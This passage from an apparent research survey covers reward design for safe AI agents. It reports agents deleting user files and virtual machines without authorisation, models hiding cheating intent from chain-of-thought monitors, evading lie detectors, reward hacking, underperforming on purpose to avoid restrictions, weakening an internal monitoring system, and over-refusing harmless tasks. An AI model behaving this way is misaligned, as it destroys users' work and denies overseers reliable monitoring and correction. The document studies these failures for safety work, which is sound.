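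Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as a ban on modifying the cheapest tickets, avoided this collapse. But over 20 rounds of training, the average reward rose only from 0.10 to 0.35, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 without rules. The rules could block forbidden changes, but they didn't help the agent determine which permitted change the customer wanted.

The researchers also had the model judge its own conduct, and its average reward on the airline tasks fell from 0.01 to zero. In a customer-service test with a smaller model, the self-judge detected every violation that the rule program did, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Models penalised by the self-judge completed no tasks and averaged 0.94 violations per run, compared with 0.38 for those penalised by the rule program.

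Li and Shi blame the false flags and describe the rule program as decisive in every repetition, but their figures are less convincing. The rule program's success rate averaged 0.33 over three repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is what one complete success and two complete failures would give. The small model was also its own judge, so the test shows little about larger, separate judges.

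### Scoring a run with a rubric

A *rubric* breaks good conduct down into a list of yes-or-no checks. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, give each task a rubric with up to four parts:

- tool-use safety (whether the agent used the right tools in a safe order)
- argument safety (whether it gave the tools correct and harmless inputs)
- response safety (whether its reply to the user was safe)
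- helpfulness

If p is the weighted share of checks that a run passes in one part, the score for that part is r = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The rubric reward is the weighted average of the parts:

R_rubric = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

A run that the model fails to finish within the length limit scores −0.5 instead. A finished run loses 0.6 points if the model doesn't write out its reasoning before the final reply. The researchers added this penalty because a model might otherwise skip its reasoning as a shortcut. The penalty depends only on whether the reasoning is present, because scoring its content can teach a model to hide its intentions.

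Averaging can let high scores in one part offset a serious harm in another. Suppose the hospital's agent has to clear out old schedules, and the tool-use part has two checks. Listing the files first has a weight of 1, and deleting only approved files has a weight of 3. An agent that lists the files, deletes the wrong ones and passes everything else scores −0.5 for tool use and 1 for each of the other parts. An agent that refuses the job scores −1 for helpfulness and 1 for each of the other parts.

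| Run | Equal weights | Strict check on deletion | Strict check and a tool-use weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes safely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Deletes the wrong files | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, deleting the wrong files scores better than refusing. Loye and colleagues allow for *strict* checks, where one failure gives the whole part a penalty score. If that score is −1, the two runs in this example tie, and the designer still has to raise the weight on tool use to make refusing score higher. Designers who use a rubric therefore still have to decide how many points to deduct for a harm.

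In the experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the training tasks and their rubrics. A language model checked whether the agent had refused, and programs carried out all the other checks. The researchers compared their rubric with two simpler rewards. The "rule reward" gave a point on harmful requests only if the agent refused and used no tools, and the "guard reward" was the verdict of a separate safety model. The risk score in this table averages the rates of harmful or unsafe behaviour on four sets of tests.

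| Model | Risk before training | Rule reward | Guard reward | Rubric reward | Tool-use score before and after rubric training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 26.0% | 15.9% | 83.7%, 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 24.8% | 85.3%, 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | model stopped working | model stopped working | 28.2% | 68.4%, 71.0% |

The rubric did clearly better than the simpler rewards on the smallest Qwen model, but only slightly better on the larger one. The averages also don't show how vulnerable the trained models remained to malicious instructions that attackers inserted into the user's request. These attacks still succeeded against the three models in 47%, 78% and 70% of cases, and training did not lower the rate for GLM-4.7-Flash.

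The failures of GLM-4.7-Flash under the simpler rewards resemble the inaction trap. About 85% of the training tasks were harmful requests, and the rule reward gave the agent credit on these only for refusing. After that training, the model scored zero on ordinary tool use. The trap may not fully explain the failures, because both Qwen models kept most of their ability under the same reward.

### Judges that compare whole runs

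A single score for a whole run can miss a risky step partway through. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions to send the user's password to a stranger. One agent ignores them, while another opens the password file and then stops. A judge that looks mainly at how each run ended might give both agents full marks, though the second came much closer to causing harm.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, had a language model compare complete runs in pairs and choose the safer and more appropriate one. Each run's reward comes from its results against the other runs in its group:

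R_judge(i) = Σ P(i, j), over every other run j

P(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers run i to run j, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers run j. With four runs per group, the reward ranges from 0 to 3. The total reward is

R = R_judge + R_format − max(0, (L − 400) / 400)

where R_format gives up to 2 points for a correctly laid-out response. The last term is a penalty for turns longer than 400 tokens, and L is the number of tokens in the turn. The researchers also trained the agent to plan, carry out a safety check when one seems necessary, and then either act or use a special "refuse" command.

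Microsoft's researchers tested three small models before and after this training.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on malicious tasks | 0.18 → 0.09 | 0.09 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.09 |
| Malicious tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
| Attacks through inserted instructions that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |

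Before training, Phi-4 refused nearly half of harmless tasks. Training corrected this but made the model less safe on every other measure in the table. Agarwal and colleagues present this as the method adapting to each model's main weakness, but a hospital that had chosen Phi-4 for its caution might not consider the change an improvement.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that scored each run separately, to isolate the effect of comparing runs. The harm score was 0.14, compared with 0.09 when the judge compared runs, and the model refused 79% of malicious tasks instead of 87%. These results support their argument about timing, but they come from one model and one way of asking for scores.

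Pairwise comparisons don't measure the size of a harm. A run that loses to another only because it asked an unnecessary question loses by one point, the same as if it had wiped a database. The rewards in a group of four also always add up to 6, so the best of four destructive runs can earn 3 points. Designers who care about rare disasters would need a separate penalty for them. The judge also has to make six comparisons for a group of four runs and 28 for a group of eight.

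These experiments and the rubric experiments mostly tested malicious requests and inserted instructions, which an agent should usually refuse. Refusal doesn't help when the request is legitimate but one careless step would destroy the user's files.

### Simulated users who edit the same files

OpenAI's Codex coding agents often work in folders that their users are editing at the same time. OpenAI noticed that the agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. A simple instruction like "clean the folder" can also lead an agent to run commands that permanently erase work.

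OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5.2-Codex to avoid undoing users' edits. During reinforcement learning, another model simulated a user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's. The agent earned extra reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training for the next model, along with new instructions in the Codex software for the agent to ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing.

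This reward works like a penalty. Giving b points to every run that leaves the user's edits alone is the same as giving b points to every run and then subtracting b from those that undo the edits. Points that every run receives don't affect which policy is best. The agent could earn this reward by doing nothing, so it also needs a reward for the task.

OpenAI measured the result by testing whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The scores come from the GPT-5.2-Codex document and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

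| Model | Destructive-action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |

The scores rose overall, but they are weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-5.2-Codex was trained with the simulated user and scored only 0.01 higher than the model before it. The larger gain came with GPT-5.3-Codex, which differed from its predecessor in many other ways. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the simulated user.

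OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes an agent that can work through millions of tokens on one task by compacting its record of earlier work. Longer runs are harder because the agent may afterwards have to undo its own changes while keeping those the user made in the meantime. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking specifically to do this, again with simulated user work, and tested it on deliberately difficult cases.

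| Result after a long run | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent undid its own changes perfectly | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| User's work preserved | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

GPT-5.3-Codex had the best score on the general test and the worst on both of these, so a designer who relied on the general test would have missed the problem. If the scores are shares of cases, GPT-5.4 Thinking failed to preserve the user's work in nearly half of the difficult cases, even after the additional training.

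### Permission rules that can change without retraining

An agent can also avoid a risky action by asking first. OpenAI used to train its models to follow a single policy on when to ask for confirmation. It instead trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a confirmation policy written in the model's instructions. OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build products on the model can add their own.

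Giving the model a policy as input makes it easier to tighten the rules as an agent gains autonomy. A hospital, for example, could require confirmation before the agent emails a patient, and relax the rule for internal messages, without retraining the model. This works only if the model follows whatever policy it receives, so training has to reward obedience to many different policies.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 1.00 for confirming financial transactions and high-stakes messages, and 0.94 for other confirmations. GPT-5.2 Thinking, trained with the old approach, got the same scores, so the advantage of the new approach is flexibility. OpenAI also tracks how often its models ask for unnecessary confirmations, since an agent that asks about everything saves its user little work.

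### The file deletions of July 2026

In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files without permission. One company founder lost almost everything on his computer, and a developer said he had lost the live database behind his product, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026). The newspaper warned that such reports were not reliable statistical evidence against the model.

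OpenAI investigated a handful of cases in which an agent had deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that most of the deletions happened when users had given the agent full access to the computer and turned off its usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing $HOME, a setting that tells programs where to find the user's personal folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake.

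Codex normally prevents this. OpenAI explained in February that, by default, Codex can edit files only in the current project folder and cannot access the internet. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the founder had turned on full access.

Training an agent to leave a user's edits alone may do little to prevent this kind of mistake, because the agent wasn't trying to undo anyone's edits. Penalising any attempt to delete a personal folder would address the mistake directly. As with other penalties, designers would still need a block as a backup.

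Before these reports, OpenAI had described a different fault in its system card for GPT-5.6. It said the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, although this remained rare. eWeek described a case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted their workspaces. Unsaved work may have been lost.

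A grader that only counted removed machines would give this run full marks. A program could reliably compare each machine's name with the user's list, which would catch the mistake at the first deletion. Credit would instead go to an agent that stopped and told the user the machines were missing.

eWeek also reports OpenAI's warning that the model could assume an action was allowed unless someone had explicitly prohibited it. A reward that penalises only a list of forbidden actions would encourage exactly this assumption, because everything off the list is free. OpenAI did not say that such a reward was the cause. To discourage the assumption, designers could penalise any irreversible action that the user had not authorised, though the grader would then need to know what the user had authorised.

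After the reports of deleted files, OpenAI updated its guidance for developers, steered users towards safer permission settings and added further safeguards, according to The Decoder. It also promised a fuller account of what had gone wrong. Changes to guidance and settings can protect users within days, whereas a new training penalty takes effect only once OpenAI has trained and released another model. These changes don't protect someone who turns on full access anyway, and that user has to rely on the model's trained behaviour.

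## Can penalties teach an agent to hide what it does?

Training can penalise only the conduct that a grader detects. If the hospital's coding agent deletes a colleague's folder and the grader misses it, the run scores as well as if the agent had done nothing wrong. A penalty can therefore teach the agent to delete fewer folders, or to delete them in ways the grader doesn't notice. Learning to delete them unnoticed doesn't require a plan to deceive, because training reinforces whichever runs scored well, including harmful ones that the grader missed.

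Suppose the agent has run out of disk space and can respond in three ways. Passing the tests earns 1 point.

| Response | Passes the tests | Deletion detected | Average score, no penalty | 2-point penalty | 5-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more space | 60% | no deletion | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delete the folder openly | 100% | 90% | 1 | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| Delete it in a way the grader usually misses | 100% | 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

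With a 2-point penalty, the hidden deletion scores highest. If the agent switches from always deleting the folder openly to always hiding the deletion, the number of flags falls from 90 per 100 runs to 10, but the agent still deletes the folder every time. Asking for space scores highest only when the penalty exceeds 4 points. If the grader never noticed hidden deletions, no penalty would make asking score highest.

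### Penalties on a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment in which GPT-4o monitored a more advanced model's reasoning during training. According to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*, the model often wrote openly that it intended to cheat. In one case it was supposed to write a complex function but wrote one that just returned "true", because the tests checked only that the function finished. The monitor caught more misconduct when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions.

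The researchers then penalised the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but learned to conceal its intentions, so the monitor stopped detecting it. The researchers warned against such penalties because readable reasoning may be one of the few ways to oversee more capable models.

A penalty on reasoning is especially easy for a model to avoid without behaving better, because the model can change what it writes and leave its actions the same. A penalty on the action itself is harder to avoid if the grader has reliable evidence of what happened. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested such a penalty in a small programming environment, where it reduced reward hacking while the model kept improving at the real task. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two other sets of programming problems, from 38% to 15% on one and from 14% to 3% on the other. But the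 method requires some information during training about the true reward or whether the model hacked, which designers of agents for offices and hospitals often lack.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied the effects of an imperfect lie detector. Their detector looked for signs of lying in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, then trained models on the labels.

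The labels followed a simple scoring rule. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2, because the simulated low-cost reviewers preferred lies they didn't recognise. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a lie picked at random is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying earns less on average than the 1 point for telling the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. Yet the group-relative training described earlier produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. These models didn't pick lies at random, because the method has a model try several answers to each question, which gives it direct feedback on which lies go undetected.

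| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Group-relative training | 95% | 8% |
| Group-relative training | 57% | 93% |
| Learning from fixed pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

A model that learns from fixed pairs doesn't try out answers of its own, so it has less opportunity to discover which lies work. Cundy and Gleave also found that honesty could depend on a *KL penalty*, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. The return becomes

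reward − β × distance from the reference model

where the distance measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, setting β below 0.05 produced undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while raising it brought lying down towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less.

Another result complicates the advice to use a strong KL penalty. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to reward hack. Only the model trained without a KL penalty gave reasoning that matched its output. This is only one pair of runs, and it concerns honest reasoning, whereas Cundy and Gleave measured honest answers. Still, training a model to stay close to a reference model may not keep both its answers and its reasoning honest.

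Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the experiment on models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The larger models were more honest before reinforcement learning began, which offset their reward models' growing preference for undetected lies, so the trend might not hold for a large model that started out less honest.

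The detector also has to suit the text it checks. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on other models' answers and then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers, the detector could wrongly flag more than half of the truthful ones. Both lie-detector papers used the detector only to label data, whereas OpenAI's 2025 experiment made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. The lie-detector papers' more hopeful results therefore don't show that penalising reasoning directly is safe.

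### When graders saw the reasoning by accident

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some graders had been able to read models' chain of thought (CoT) during part of the models' training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs.

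In its two main checks, OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores and that the models' *monitorability* changed little. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and other evidence. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

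Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed that serious damage was unlikely, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's checks to detect. For example, if a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to about one in 67,000 of all training runs (0.1% of the 1.5% affected). Average scores would barely change, but the model might still learn not to mention the wish.

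Whether so few examples could teach this depends partly on how much reinforcement learning the model received, which OpenAI keeps secret. The company ran experiments that deliberately graded reasoning, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model. In these experiments, it studied properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to omit rare admissions faster or slower than it learns to change those properties. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had taught models to suppress worrying statements.

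Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning to grading in 8% of training runs for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI found its own mistake only after building a program to search past training runs, so a rule against grading reasoning also needs an automatic check.

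### Models that reason about their grader

A model can hide misconduct more easily if it can work out what its grader checks. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning that came before any safety training. As this stage progressed, the model reasoned more often about how its work would be scored or monitored, even in some tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed.

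The researchers then compared a late version from this stage with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Runs with reasoning about grading or oversight | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log under pressure | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the later training, which appeared to succeed on the log test, had made the model more honest or had merely stopped it from writing down its reasoning about a grader. Such reasoning isn't harmful in itself, and the rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout the stage they studied.

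Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. They call a model *reward-seeking* if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They train two copies of the model on invented articles and papers. One copy learns that the grader prefers one style of programming while OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy learns the opposite. The measure is

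grader gap = use of style A when the grader prefers A − use of style A when the grader prefers B

If the first copy used style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader rather than the other authority.

In o3, before safety training, the gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same method showed that the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the reward. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded had far more effect on whether it kept its promise in a late version than in an early one.

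To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood had trained to reward hack. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The larger gap supports the measure, though the o3 results don't show how reward-seeking the released model was.

If a penalty mainly changes what an agent believes its grader rewards, the agent may return to the old behaviour when it thinks nobody is checking. According to Reuters, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal monitoring system, and said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

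### Keeping reasoning out of the grader's sight

One remedy is to have graders score the model's answers and actions without seeing its reasoning, while a separate monitor can still read that reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) supports this approach. In almost every setting OpenAI tested, a monitor did substantially better with the reasoning than with actions and answers alone. Monitorability did not fall materially over two of the company's large training runs, though OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might reduce it.

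An agent can learn to keep revealing information out of its reasoning even if the grader never sees that reasoning. Suppose a monitor reads the coding agent's reasoning, staff check the runs it flags, and the agent loses points for each deletion they confirm. The penalty then falls mainly on deletions that the reasoning revealed, so training would favour deletions that the reasoning doesn't reveal. To avoid this, staff can use command logs or random sampling to choose which runs to check for penalties, and use the monitor only to learn what is going wrong. Even then, training on a model's outputs can affect its reasoning, as Redwood's reviewer notes.

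*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes the opposite approach and rewards a model for revealing what influenced it. The researchers change the prompt to push the model towards a particular answer. They then check whether the model gave that answer, and separately check whether its reasoning openly cited the change as a reason and committed to the answer.

| | Reasoning discloses the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
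|---|---|---|
| Model gives the suggested answer | 4 | −2 |
| Model doesn't give it | −2 | 0 |

A model that follows the suggestion gains 6 points by saying so. But following it openly scores 4 points more than ignoring it, so designers would need to use harmless suggestions to avoid rewarding the model for following bad ones. The reward also depends on a monitor's judgement of the reasoning, so a model might learn to write disclosures that pass the monitor's check without reporting everything that influenced it.

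### Holding some detectors out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used for labelling. Suppose two monitors each flag 100 of 10,000 runs before training with a penalty, and only the first affects the reward. If both flag 10 runs afterwards, the behaviour has probably become rarer. If the first flags 10 and the second still flags 90, the agent has probably learned to avoid the first monitor.

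The second detector should use different evidence from the first, such as file records. The second detector stops being independent if designers train twenty versions of the agent and release the one it flags least. Choosing this way favours versions the detector can't catch, even though its results aren't part of the reward. Designers could keep a third detector for a final check and not use it to choose between versions.

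### Repairing the environment

Designers can also remove opportunities to cheat. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks in which the grader runs the agent's solution in a separate environment, so changes to the agent's own workspace can't directly carry over to the tests. The developers also delete old files and project history that might reveal the answer. A model then examines solutions that pass, and confirmed hacks receive zero reward. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes excluding confirmed hacks from training and using detected cases to tighten the environment's restrictions.

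An agent still gains from undetected hacks whether detected hacks receive zero reward or are excluded, as illustrated by the advantages in a group of four attempts. An honest pass or an undetected hack earns 1 point, and an honest failure earns 0.

| Attempt | Detected hacks earn zero | Detected hacks excluded | Exploit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest pass | +0.5 | +0.33 | +0.75 |
| Honest failure | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
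| Detected hack | −0.5 | none | −0.25 |
| Undetected hack | +0.5 | +0.33 | −0.25 |

Training stops reinforcing an undetected hack only if designers remove the exploit, and they have to find it first. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a deliberate search of the model's training environments. The search found many exploits that had not appeared during training and that earlier cleaning had missed.

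Repairs are less useful for risks that the agent will face again after training. If the hospital gave its coding agent unlimited disk space during training, the agent would have no reason to delete anyone's folder, but it would also never learn what to do when a real disk filled up. To teach it that, the training environment has to keep disk space limited, and the grader needs a reliable record of which files the agent deleted.

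### Rewarding wanted conduct

Designers can also reward honesty and care directly, in the hope that these habits carry over to situations no grader covers. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI. They wrote realistic conversations in which a model could show traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of these conversations into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one trained without them using the same amount of computation.

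The model with the added training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception, reward hacking and harmful agent behaviour. If each result were an independent coin toss, 44 or more improvements would happen less than once in a million tries. The evaluations overlap, though, so one change in the model could have improved many of the results at once.

In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception outside health. It was also harder to push into bad behaviour with hostile prompts, but still responded to helpful ones. Another test suggested that it better resisted later training on bad medical advice. However, the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some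 of the difference.

The results don't show that rewarding good conduct works better than penalising bad conduct, because the main comparison was with ordinary training. In its report on the study, The Decoder adds that nobody has directly compared this method with Anthropic's, which trains models on a written statement of values. A reward for honesty has the same weakness as a penalty for dishonesty, since a lie that the grader mistakes for the truth still earns the reward.

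A reward-seeking model could also do well on many of these evaluations if it recognised what they were checking. The gains on tests with different tasks and graders make narrow imitation less likely, but they don't rule out a general habit of looking for what a grader rewards. Comparing the grader gap in models with and without the added training would help to show whether the training encouraged that habit.
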